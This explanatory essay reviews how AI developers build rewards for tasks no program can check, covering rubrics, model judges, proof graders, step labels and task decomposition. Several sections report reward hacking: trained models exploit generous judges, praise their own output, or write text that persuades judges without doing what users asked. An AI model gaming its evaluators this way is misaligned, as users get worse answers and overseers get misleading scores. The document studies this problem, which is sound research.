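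The test also suggests that whether a task can be checked may depend as much on the model's ability as on the task. In 2023, models' attempts were so poor that a grader would have struggled to rank them, so reinforcement learning on this task would have looked impossible. Once models wrote partly correct programs, a grader could use the same 14 requirements to tell better attempts from worse ones. Developers now use written criteria as rewards.

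This was only one task, however, and it was relatively easy to judge. The researcher knew what a correct program should contain because someone had already done the experiment and published it. Nobody can list what a correct answer should contain for a research question whose answer is unknown, or be sure that a list of requirements for a transit system includes everything its passengers will care about. Later models' training data may also have included more discussion of the original paper.

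Counting criteria can also overstate a model's ability. Hong and colleagues warn that the 65 per cent score may mostly reflect the easier criteria, since models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments anyone could run. Every one of those outputs would still have needed revision or been discarded. A partial score can show that a model is getting closer to acceptable work, but people hand the work over only when the results are good enough. Epoch AI now partly automates one of its tasks, making basic charts, and has dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

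## Can a reward be built for work no program can check?

Developers can build a reward for work no program can check, but on present evidence it is more trustworthy for short stories than for medical advice. Epoch AI scored office work by counting how many written criteria it met. If a language model marks the answers, this kind of count can serve as a reward for millions of answers that nobody has time to read. But the marking is fallible and the criteria are incomplete, and a model in training can get a higher reward by exploiting both faults.

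### From a checklist to a score

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often specific to one question. Each criterion has a weight, and a language model acting as judge decides whether an answer meets it. Let sᵢ be 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it doesn't, and let wᵢ be the weight. With m criteria, the usual reward is

R = (w₁s₁ + … + wₘsₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ)

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about sudden chest pain. A rubric for the answer might check that it tells the person to call an ambulance (weight 5), names the warning signs of a heart attack (weight 3) and uses plain language (weight 2). An answer that meets the first and third criteria scores (5 + 2)/10 = 0.7. GRPO then compares the scores of several answers to the same question, as it does in RLVR. Checking a mathematics answer against a key amounts to using a rubric with a single criterion, as Gunjal, Wang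 and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rubrics as Rewards*.

The researchers had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid, and the researchers gave each label a weight (1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, graded responses either against each criterion separately or against the whole rubric with a single mark out of ten. The single mark worked better overall.

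A comparison on HealthBench, a test made of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, suggests that a good reference answer helps nearly as much as a rubric, and that using both adds a few points. A model trained on the judge's overall impression scored 23.9 per cent. The score rose to 31.7 per cent when the judge could compare each answer with a reference answer, and to 32.0 per cent with rubrics that a model had written without seeing one. Rubrics based on reference answers gave 35.9 per cent, about the same as the doctors' own rubrics (34.8).

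### Making the criteria precise

Some rubric criteria require more knowledge from the judge than others. The judge has to know the science to decide whether an answer "provides a scientifically accurate explanation" of why water expands when it freezes, but only has to read the answer to check whether it mentions hydrogen bonding. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *QUBRIC* that nobody can write many criteria that can be checked just by reading the answer for a request as broad as "explain machine learning", so they rewrite the question as well as the rubric.

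Their method collects key points from the answers of four strong models and builds a realistic scenario whose solution depends on one or two of those points. When a model narrowed questions without this step, the new questions often referred to guidelines or documents that didn't exist, so no answer could pass. The researchers kept questions that the model in training passed 20 to 50 per cent of the time. Rubric training on the original questions lowered its score on a test of difficult requests from 71.0 to 68.6, while training on the rewritten ones raised it to 76.5. Because the rewritten questions are easier to judge than the originals, any benefit for the original kind of question has to come from transfer.

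A little expert time can also guide a whole training run. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard asked experts to grade about 100 rewritten search queries and explain their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, which a model judge then applied throughout training.

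Their experiment also shows that a reward has to differ between attempts, so that training has something to learn from, and has to track quality. When the reward was 1 for finding the right passage and 0 otherwise, rewards differed within only 6.5 per cent of the groups of eight attempts, and GRPO learned nothing from the rest. Grading the search results by degrees raised that share to 41.4 per cent, but the trained model found the answer no more often than a search with the user's original question. Performance improved only when the researchers added the experts' criteria.

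A fixed rubric can stop being useful as training goes on. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write fiction using one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving by that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The researchers therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight. Their judge, a frozen copy of the model from before training, compared stories in pairs, and a story's reward was the share of the other stories it beat. Eight stories make 28 pairs for each criterion, which takes far more judging than marking each story once. The model trained this way was still improving after 1,000 steps.

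These four designs faced very different final tests.

| Design | Final test | Who or what graded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | HealthBench | GPT-4o-mini, which was also the training judge | Up to 31% higher than with a reward for overall impression |
| Gunjal and colleagues | GPQA Diamond science questions | Multiple-choice answer key | Up to 7% higher than with a reward for overall impression |
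| Zhang and colleagues | Chinese legal reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4, which was not the training judge | From 54.0 to 62.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Reasoning about stories | Exact match with known answers | From 64.5 to 68.8 |
| Bansal and colleagues | Finding a passage that contains the answer among the top three results | A program with known answers | From 71.9% to 74.0% |
| Motwani and colleagues | Short stories | Three professional annotators | Preferred to the untrained model's stories 70.5% of the time |

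The gains on tasks with an answer key can't be due to a lenient judge, but they are modest, and a program can check those tasks. Bansal and colleagues also had two outside models rate the final answers, and both ratings rose slightly, though the raters could see the correct answers. The stories were the only hard-to-judge task that people judged. The annotators compared them with the untrained model's stories, not with stories produced after ordinary rubric training, so the comparisons confirm that the stories improved but not that the changing criteria were the reason.

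### When the judge is too generous

Suppose eight answers about chest pain all mention the ambulance in plain language but leave out the warning signs. An accurate judge gives each 0.7, so the model learns nothing from the group. Now suppose the judge wrongly credits an answer with the warning signs 20 per cent of the time, independently for each answer. The chance that this happens to at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83 per cent. If it happens to exactly one, that answer scores 1.0 and gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer among eight to a mathematics problem. Training then reinforces that answer, although it is no better than the others.

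A model judge's mistakes tend to follow patterns, so they can repeatedly reward the same kind of answer. Training can tolerate a good deal of random error because independent mistakes favour different kinds of answer at different times. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes answers that gained credit by claiming to be correct. Often every answer to a question received full marks, which left the model nothing to learn from. According to *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learning to predict how software would respond could raise its score by praising its own output. The developers responded by basing part of the reward on fixed rules that praise could not influence.

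Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much such errors can affect a model. They compared the verdicts of possible training judges with the majority verdict of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Agreement, medicine | Wrong passes, medicine | Agreement, science | Wrong passes, science |
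|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

The wrong-pass rate is a share of all verdicts, including those on criteria the answer met. If the answers in medicine had failed half the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have wrongly passed about one in five of the failed ones, as in the example above.

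The researchers trained one model with GPT-4o-mini as judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, they measured the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini in medicine, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent, so by the end most of the apparent progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something implied as stated, or accepted a passage on roughly the right topic.

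Gunjal and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, both in training and for the final HealthBench score, so some of their 31 per cent gain may come from the model learning what that judge accepts. Probably not all of it does, because in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the HealthBench score rose for 200 steps and then lost only a quarter of its gain.

### When a better score means a worse answer

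A more accurate judge did not solve the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then had the three stronger models compare its medical answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the stronger models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of questions, but without it they chose the untrained model's on 78.4 per cent. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers were more complete (+1.07) but less accurate (−0.85), less relevant (−1.10) and much less concise (−2.91).

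The rubrics help to explain this. About 90 per cent of the weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9 per cent on things it should avoid or get right. It is much easier to list the facts and disclaimers that belong in an answer than every way it could mislead or ramble. A model can therefore keep earning marks by adding material. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as likely but unproven, since they didn't retrain with different rubric weights.

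*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests another explanation, that the fault lies in adding up the criteria. If the chest pain rubric had 20 more criteria about diet, rest and hydration, each with a weight of 1, an answer that never mentions an ambulance could score 25/30, or 0.83, while one that says only "call an ambulance", in plain language, would score 7/30, or 0.23. In the paper's experiment, training on medical rubrics raised a small Qwen model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on doctor-written criteria that were not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case.

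The researchers then grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, so that a group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss, whereas cutting the length of the answers by 42 per cent recovered almost none. Their full method also voids a group if the answer does something harmful, such as delaying urgent care. The model trained with this method scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than with ordinary rubric training but far below the untrained model. A model judge, not a doctor, applied the doctors' criteria.

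Other subjects gave different results. In creative writing, two judges from different model families, without a rubric, almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in about 1 per cent of pairs and the other in 90 per cent. At least one must judge scientific quality poorly, so a judge without a rubric can't be treated as the final authority either. The good results for writing agree with those from Motwani and colleagues' human annotators. A reader can see most of what matters in a short story but may miss that a well-written medical answer gets the one important decision wrong.

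### Judges that reason before scoring

Another approach is to have the judge reason before it gives a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen models as judges, using scores from the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the right answers. This made judging a checkable task. Some judges gave a score directly, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then used each judge to train other models and had GPT-OSS-120B grade those models' work.

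As usually happens, models trained with judges that scored directly came close to full marks from their own judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B eventually fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. When the judges reasoned before scoring, both scores kept rising. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning produced better results than those that wrote about 40.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers didn't predict this difference. A judge that scored directly, using a rubric, agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely than the best reasoning judge (89.7 against 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the models trained with it still ended up exploiting it. During training, a judge has to grade answers unlike those in its test, including answers that succeed because it misjudges them.

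The high scores were misleading. The researchers read one model's outputs and found that it had learned to write text that persuaded judges of its merit without doing what the user had asked. The same approach worked on GPT-4.1 in a popular benchmark, where this small model scored 89.6 per cent in creative writing, just ahead of DeepSeek-R1. Changing the instructions to GPT-OSS-120B did not stop it.

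This result undermines a common safeguard. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) detects reward hacking by grading the same answers with the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't make one score rise while the other falls, so a growing gap is good evidence of exploitation. But exploitation can also occur without a gap, because both judges may have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues discovered the weakness in their case only by reading the answers.

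Reward models trained on people's preferences fail in a similar way. In tests on clinical counselling and creative writing, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training kept raising the reward model's score while results on outside benchmarks declined. It still argues for keeping such models, because they can hold information about quality that is hard to write down as criteria. It proposes adding penalties as new faults appear during training.

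### Models that grade themselves

If no stronger judge is available, a model can grade its own work. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes several answers, scores them, trains on its own preferences, and repeats the process. A later version has the model rate its own judgements too, and corrects for a bias towards long answers. *SIGMA* (2026) makes the grading stricter by checking each criterion in a separate call, so that an answer's other merits don't influence the verdict. Its judge sees the answer but not the chain of thought behind it.

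Self-grading can lead to the same drift as majority voting. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that rewards tied to a model's confidence give too much credit to its most confident mistakes. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for the accuracy at which improvement turns into decline. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer safely, changed some of its grades, and treated GPT-5's judgments as correct.

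When the model's grades initially matched GPT-5's 84.8 per cent of the time, three rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9 to 92.2 per cent. At 80.6 per cent agreement, quality barely changed, and at 72.1 per cent it fell by 13.3 points. The turning point differed for another model, so 80 per cent is not a general threshold.

Most of the decline came from the judge changing along with the model. Zhu and colleagues repeated the run at 72.1 per cent agreement but froze the judge after the first round. Quality then fell by only 0.1 points over the next two rounds, compared with 12.8 points when the model kept updating its own judge. A judge that is wrong more than a quarter of the time may therefore do little harm over a few rounds if it is frozen. When a model grades itself, learning from bad grades makes it a worse grader, which leads to still worse grades. Motwani and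 colleagues' frozen judge avoids this problem, though it can't correct its own blind spots either.

### Proofs

Proofs are a middle case because each one is either valid or not, but an answer key can't show which. A model can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning, and many theorems have no final number to compare. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training for this reason. Later in 2025, the company described a trained proof grader in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

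The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems that required proofs and had a model attempt them. Mathematicians scored a sample of the attempts, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors, and 0 for a fatal flaw. DeepSeek then trained a grading model, which it calls the verifier, to list a proof's faults and predict the mathematicians' score. The verifier's reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its predicted score and s is the mathematicians' score.

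The verifier could still get this reward on a flawed proof if it predicted the right score but invented the flaw. Mathematicians therefore also rated the verifier's analyses, and the researchers used these ratings to train a second grading model to decide whether the reported faults were real and justified the score. When they added this model's rating to the verifier's reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. The quality figures also came from the second grading model, so they are not an independent measure.

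The model that writes proofs has to assess its own work as well. Apart from a requirement about format, its reward is

R = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of its analysis)

A model that rates its own fatally flawed proof as perfect gets a reward of 0, while one that reports the flaw and explains it well gets 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1. The model therefore gets more reward if it finds and repairs mistakes before finishing and reports any that remain. Without this training, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to rate it correct even when the separate verifier easily found faults.

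In the last two rounds of training, the graders took over all labelling of new proofs from mathematicians. The first grader analysed each proof many times independently, and the second checked any faults it reported. For the final tests, the system kept a pool of candidate proofs for each problem, analysed each proof 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the results. The model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90.

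Repeated grading works well if the grader has some chance of detecting each flaw. If that chance is an independent 10 per cent in each analysis, 64 analyses would all miss a given flaw only 0.1 per cent of the time (0.9⁶⁴). A flaw that the grader can never detect would get through any number of analyses.

Formal proof checkers avoid this weakness. In a language such as Lean, the author writes every step in a form that a program can check against the rules of logic, so proofs become checkable again. Google DeepMind used Lean in this way to train AlphaProof, which solved three problems from the 2024 olympiad. The difficulty is then to translate the theorem correctly into the formal language, because the program will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

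OpenAI has said less about its approach. In July 2025 it announced that an experimental model had also solved five of that year's six olympiad problems. Three former medallists graded the proofs. Alexander Wei, who worked on the model, said that long proofs are hard to verify and that progress on them required going beyond clear-cut, checkable rewards. His colleague Noam Brown said the team had developed new techniques for hard-to-verify tasks. OpenAI didn't explain these techniques in the announcement, so it is evidence that such a method exists but doesn't show what the reward was.

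Trained graders and formal checkers can both work without a known solution, so they may have been part of the systems that solved so many open problems in 2026. But DeepSeek's description of its own model doesn't show how other developers trained theirs. Mathematicians can check a finished proof line by line, but they can't check a research plan that way, because its value may depend on experiments that nobody has run.

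### A judge that is better than the writer

All these rewards depend on the judge recognising good work more reliably than the model can produce it. Motwani and colleagues measure this difference by letting a model choose the best of N of its own answers. They define the generation-verification gap as the average quality of the chosen answer minus that of a single answer.

A simple case shows why training needs such a gap. Suppose a model writes a good story one time in four. It writes two, and when exactly one is good, it picks that one with probability q. The chance that its choice is good is

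0.25² + 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 × q = 0.0625 + 0.375q

| Chance of picking the better story (q) | Chance that the chosen story is good |
|---|---|
| 40% | 21% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 40% |

A judge that is right 50 per cent of the time does no better than chance, so choosing with it gains nothing. If it is right less often than that, training on its choices would make the model worse. Motwani and colleagues found a gap in fiction, with GPT-5.2 deciding which stories were better. The gap grew with the number of stories to choose from, and was larger for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 4 billion.

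The gap is not automatic, though. DeepSeek's models could not reliably find faults in their own proofs until they had trained on mathematicians' grades, and in Epoch AI's office tests models preferred their own output to better human work. The gap can also close as training succeeds, because a model that has learned all it can from its judge is left with the mistakes the judge can't detect. This is why DeepSeek kept retraining its verifier on newer and harder proofs. Developers can also strengthen a judge by giving it more time to think or by splitting the judging into smaller tasks, but they have no gap to use when the work is beyond any available judge.

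### Criteria that somebody could write

Someone also has to know what belongs in a rubric. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that medical rubric rewards remain tied to human records and standards even when a model does the grading. Models can write rubrics, but *RubricBench* (2026) found that model judges did consistently worse with their own rubrics than with human-written ones, and that more computation did not close the gap. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of research on rubrics, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) put the average improvement from switching to human rubrics at 27 per cent. They also cite a case in which carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge to 42.9 per cent, from 55.6 per cent with no rubric.

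Even experts can't put everything they know into a rubric. In a study of legal work that Chen and colleagues describe, rankings based on rubric scores correlated at only 0.150 with the true order of quality, while rankings based on pairwise comparisons correlated at 0.908. Lawyers may be able to recognise the better of two documents without being able to say in advance what would make it better. Rubrics are also least informative about the best answers, because all answers that meet every criterion get the same reward, even if some are good and others excellent.

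The survey also reports a mathematical result that no fixed, finite list of criteria can work for every task, because some measure of quality will always be unrelated to the list's scores. For example, two research plans may meet the same criteria and receive identical rewards, although only one would work. Writing new criteria for each task helps, as long as somebody knows which differences matter.

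Sometimes only the outcome can show which of a rubric's criteria matter. In one business study in the survey, researchers compared rubric scores with whether customers went on to buy. Some criteria predicted sales well and others were almost unrelated to them, even though experts had thought they all mattered. The company could learn this because sales figures arrive quickly. A planner would have to wait about ten years to make the same comparison for a single design of Christiano and colleagues' transit system.

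## Has decomposition supplied a useful training signal in practice?

Splitting hard tasks into parts has produced a usable training signal in several experiments. In nearly all of them, though, a person could have judged the whole task with more time, or someone already had the answer. The attempts differ in who decides how to split the task, what reward trains the model, and whether the model then learns from the combined answer, as it does in iterated amplification.

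### People working in ten-minute turns

Christiano and colleagues' 2018 experiment used exact rules for splitting problems, so it left open whether people can split up real ones. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, tested this without any machine learning. It called the idea factored cognition, in which a group solves a hard problem through small subtasks that can each be done without knowing anything about the rest.

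In an early relay trial between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both a mathematical idea and a working program. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. *Solving math problems by relay*, by Goldhaber and Evans, reports that the players worked for a total of 48 hours and solved four puzzles. A single player would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Divided equally among the 40 puzzles, 48 hours is 72 minutes each, enough for one person to finish many of them.

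The longest chain had 41 players, and a mistake in one line of code survived to the end, probably because it was hard to find in ten minutes. One player remembered opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step. Turns went better when an earlier player had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

Goldhaber and Evans draw only a weak conclusion, since the players were inexperienced and few of them worked on each problem. Players in the relay also passed the whole problem from one person to the next instead of dividing it into separate questions. Because Project Euler checks answers automatically, the trial could test whether people can divide work, but not whether dividing it can replace a grader.

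Ought (2018) was also building Mosaic, a web app in which people answer a question by asking subquestions. Ought later used decomposition to judge answers, which is closer to what a reward has to do. In one experiment (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then argued for the claim with quotations and, in a deeper version, subclaims. A second expert added quotations against each step. Judges saw one step without the others and estimated how likely it was to hold. Ought accepted a claim only if every step passed.

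| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Ought set the pass marks for each row after seeing the judgements, mainly to keep false claims out. With another plausible pass mark, accuracy in the last row fell to 59 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for rejecting every claim. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that subclaims helped.

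Errors compound when every step must pass. If judges wrongly reject a sound step 10 per cent of the time, independently, they will accept a true claim with four steps 66 per cent of the time (0.9⁴) and one with 20 steps 12 per cent of the time. Missing context caused other errors. One false claim described a film's characters as high-school activists and cited quotations that called them "kids" and "brats". Other parts of the review made clear that they were older, but that evidence was scattered and no short quotation could correct the impression.

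These results give little reason to assume that many small judgements will add up to a sound one. But they don't rule out amplification, which was meant to work with far more steps than a few volunteers can carry out and with models that have learned good ways to split tasks. Ought later moved on to Elicit, a research tool that one of its founders described as a bet on decomposition.

### Summarising books from the bottom up

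OpenAI ran the largest early test of building human judgement of a whole task from judgements of its parts, with Christiano as one of the team's two managers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 models to summarise books, mostly novels, averaging over 100,000 words. Because the models could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, a fixed program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then repeatedly summarised groups of summaries until only one was left.

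People supplied the training signal, first by writing summaries for the model to imitate and later by choosing between pairs of the model's own summaries. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trained the summariser on those predictions. Someone judging a summary of several chapters read only the lower-level summaries that went into it. Reading the whole book would have made each judgement over 50 times as expensive.

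For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5 per cent of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15 per cent scored 5, which human summaries sometimes scored too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than people's, and many read like lists of events.

Whole-book summaries scored lower than the summaries at any single level, because mistakes built up from one level to the next. Some mistakes came from splitting the book. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand in a dance, and a model that saw only that passage summarised it as a marriage proposal. In a mystery novel, a summary may omit a detail that seems minor until a late chapter explains it.

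Wu and colleagues also compared models trained on judgements from every level with models trained only on the start of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the one summary that combined them). Both kinds did about equally well, and the last model trained on every level was noticeably worse than the one before it. Adding the judgements near the top of the tree, where people most need a model's help, brought no clear benefit. People had some help even in the smaller set, so assisted judgement did not fail. But amplification requires the signal to get stronger as the tree grows, and here it did not.

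The project also left out distillation, since no model learned to summarize a whole book directly. That would have required a model that could read far more text at once, and would have saved little computation because most of the work was at the lowest level of the decomposition.

### Marking mathematics step by step

Process supervision breaks up the task of judging an answer rather than the task of producing it. A model writes out its solution, and a person marks each step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, tested this at DeepMind on school word problems with a 70-billion-parameter model. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer had a mistake in its working.

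| Training | How the system chose among 96 attempts | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Judge trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Judge trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
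| Imitation of people's worked solutions | Judge trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The final answers were about equally accurate, but models that learned from people's working made fewer reasoning mistakes. One model trained on final answers reached a correct answer even though it wrote that "there are 2 days in a day". The figures for faulty working are rough because raters disagreed. The 19.8 per cent in the first row would be 7.9 per cent if both raters had to find a mistake, and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

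A judge trained only on final answers was nearly as good at finding flawed reasoning as one trained on step labels. Its verdicts matched human step labels 85 per cent of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it had trained on only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is simpler for the model than working out the answer.

They also ran a training loop similar to amplification's. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step, the step judge picked the best, and the model learned to imitate the resulting solution. This gave 12.9 per cent wrong answers and 3.8 per cent faulty working. A similar loop with the final-answer judge did just as well (12.7 and 3.4 per cent), so the step labels brought no extra benefit in training. Uesato and colleagues warn that mathematics is a favourable case for judging by final answers, because bad working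 seldom leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating users may well lead to high satisfaction ratings. They add that people can only mark steps they understand, and mention amplification as a way to help.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clear advantage for step labels on harder problems. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, and a model based on GPT-4 learned to predict their marks. The researchers scored each solution by multiplying the predicted probabilities that each step was correct. For example, ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, which falls to 0.17 if one step drops to 0.2.

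When the judge trained on step labels chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of the test problems, more than majority voting or a judge trained on final answers. On recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, the step judge reached 72.9 per cent, the final-answer judge 63.8 per cent and majority voting 61.3 per cent. The two judges had learned from different solutions, so the researchers also trained smaller judges on identical ones, using the large step judge to supply the labels. The judges trained on step labels did better at every amount of data. Step labels show where a mistake is, which can't be learned from a wrong final answer alone.

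But even this work used an answer key. The labellers could see the correct final answer while they marked, and Lightman and colleagues mostly showed them convincing solutions that reached a wrong answer. The researchers also trained only the grader and did not use it to improve the model that wrote the solutions. They therefore showed that people's judgements of steps can make a better grader, but not that those judgements can replace the answer key.

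### Where step labels come from now

Expert marking is expensive, and researchers soon looked for ways to automate it, as in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024). *LeanPRM* (2026) describes an earlier system, Math-Shepherd, which judges a step by having the model continue from it several times and counting how many continuations reach the correct answer. If six of eight continuations succeed from one step but only one of eight succeeds from the next, the second step probably contains a mistake. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from the proof checker Lean. Both methods avoid human marking by relying again on something a program can check.

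Models trained to judge reasoning steps also typically failed to generalise to mathematics harder than two standard problem sets, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), and did worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that learned step judges can be gamed, a problem that RLVR had reduced for final answers. DeepSeek had dropped step rewards partly because of such gaming.

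Agents make the problem worse. When a task consists of many actions, it is often unclear whether a particular action was right, so developers have to estimate its value from the final outcome. Developers who train a team of agents have the same difficulty deciding how much credit each agent deserves.

### Models that divide work among copies of themselves

Language models can now decide for themselves how to split up a task. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put a long text into a programming environment instead of giving it to the model directly. The model sees only the text's length and a short extract. It writes code to search the text, cut it up, send the pieces to other language models and combine their replies. In a related design, described in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), each copy of the model solves its subproblem separately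 and returns only the answer, as the copies of X do in amplification.

OpenAI's book project would hardly need decomposition today, because GPT-5 can read 272,000 tokens at once and a 100,000-word novel is about 133,000 tokens, at a typical four tokens for every three words. But models become less reliable as texts get longer, especially when the answer depends on every part. On a test that involves comparing pairs of entries throughout a text, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 by itself and 58.0 when it could call a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, on the pieces. Its score rose to 76.0 when the models it called could also call models, up to three levels deep.

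Extra levels of recursion don't always help. On a related test, Qwen3-Coder scored 48 with one level and 32 with three, because it often made errors in its code and its helpers made them too. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) tried to reproduce the results with DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2, and found that deeper recursion severely harmed performance and led to redundant calls.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing amplification's main assumption, that a person who divides up the work can improve on what a model does alone. They had GPT-5.2 work on problems made of connected subproblems, first alone, then with helpers, and finally with helpers and hints about how to split the work.

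| Problems | Alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| All five subjects | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did far worse with helpers than alone until it had advice on how to split the problems. So a good split mattered a lot, and the model often failed to find one. But these problems were built from connected parts, so they suit the method better than most real work does.

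These gains with GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 came from using decomposition while the models worked, not from training them. Zhang and colleagues also ran two small training experiments. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 1,000 filtered runs by a 480-billion-parameter model, which improved its results by a median of 28.3 per cent across four tasks. The smaller model learned from a stronger one how to manage helpers, whereas in amplification it would have learned the answers of a team of its own copies. In the second, they used RLVR to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find and reproduce passages in long texts, and the skill carried over to texts about 16 times as long.

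### Was any of them trained without an outside score?

| System | Who chose the split | What trained the model | Did it learn to give the combined answer directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book summaries, Wu and colleagues | A fixed program | People's summaries and choices between summaries | No |
| Step-by-step loop, Uesato and colleagues | The model, by writing in steps | A judge trained on people's step labels | It learned the whole worked solution |
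| Step judge, Lightman and colleagues | The model, by writing in steps | Step labels from people who saw the right answer | No, only the judge was trained |
| Recursive model with 8 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues | The model | Filtered runs by a larger model | No, it learned to split and delegate |
| Recursive model with 4 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues | The model | RLVR | No, it learned to split and delegate |

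Only the book summariser clearly trained without reference answers, and people could have judged its summaries by reading the books. Uesato and colleagues' labellers could see a reference solution. Zhang and colleagues probably also filtered the 8-billion-parameter model's examples for correctness, since they call the method rejection fine-tuning, which usually means keeping only the runs that reach a right answer.

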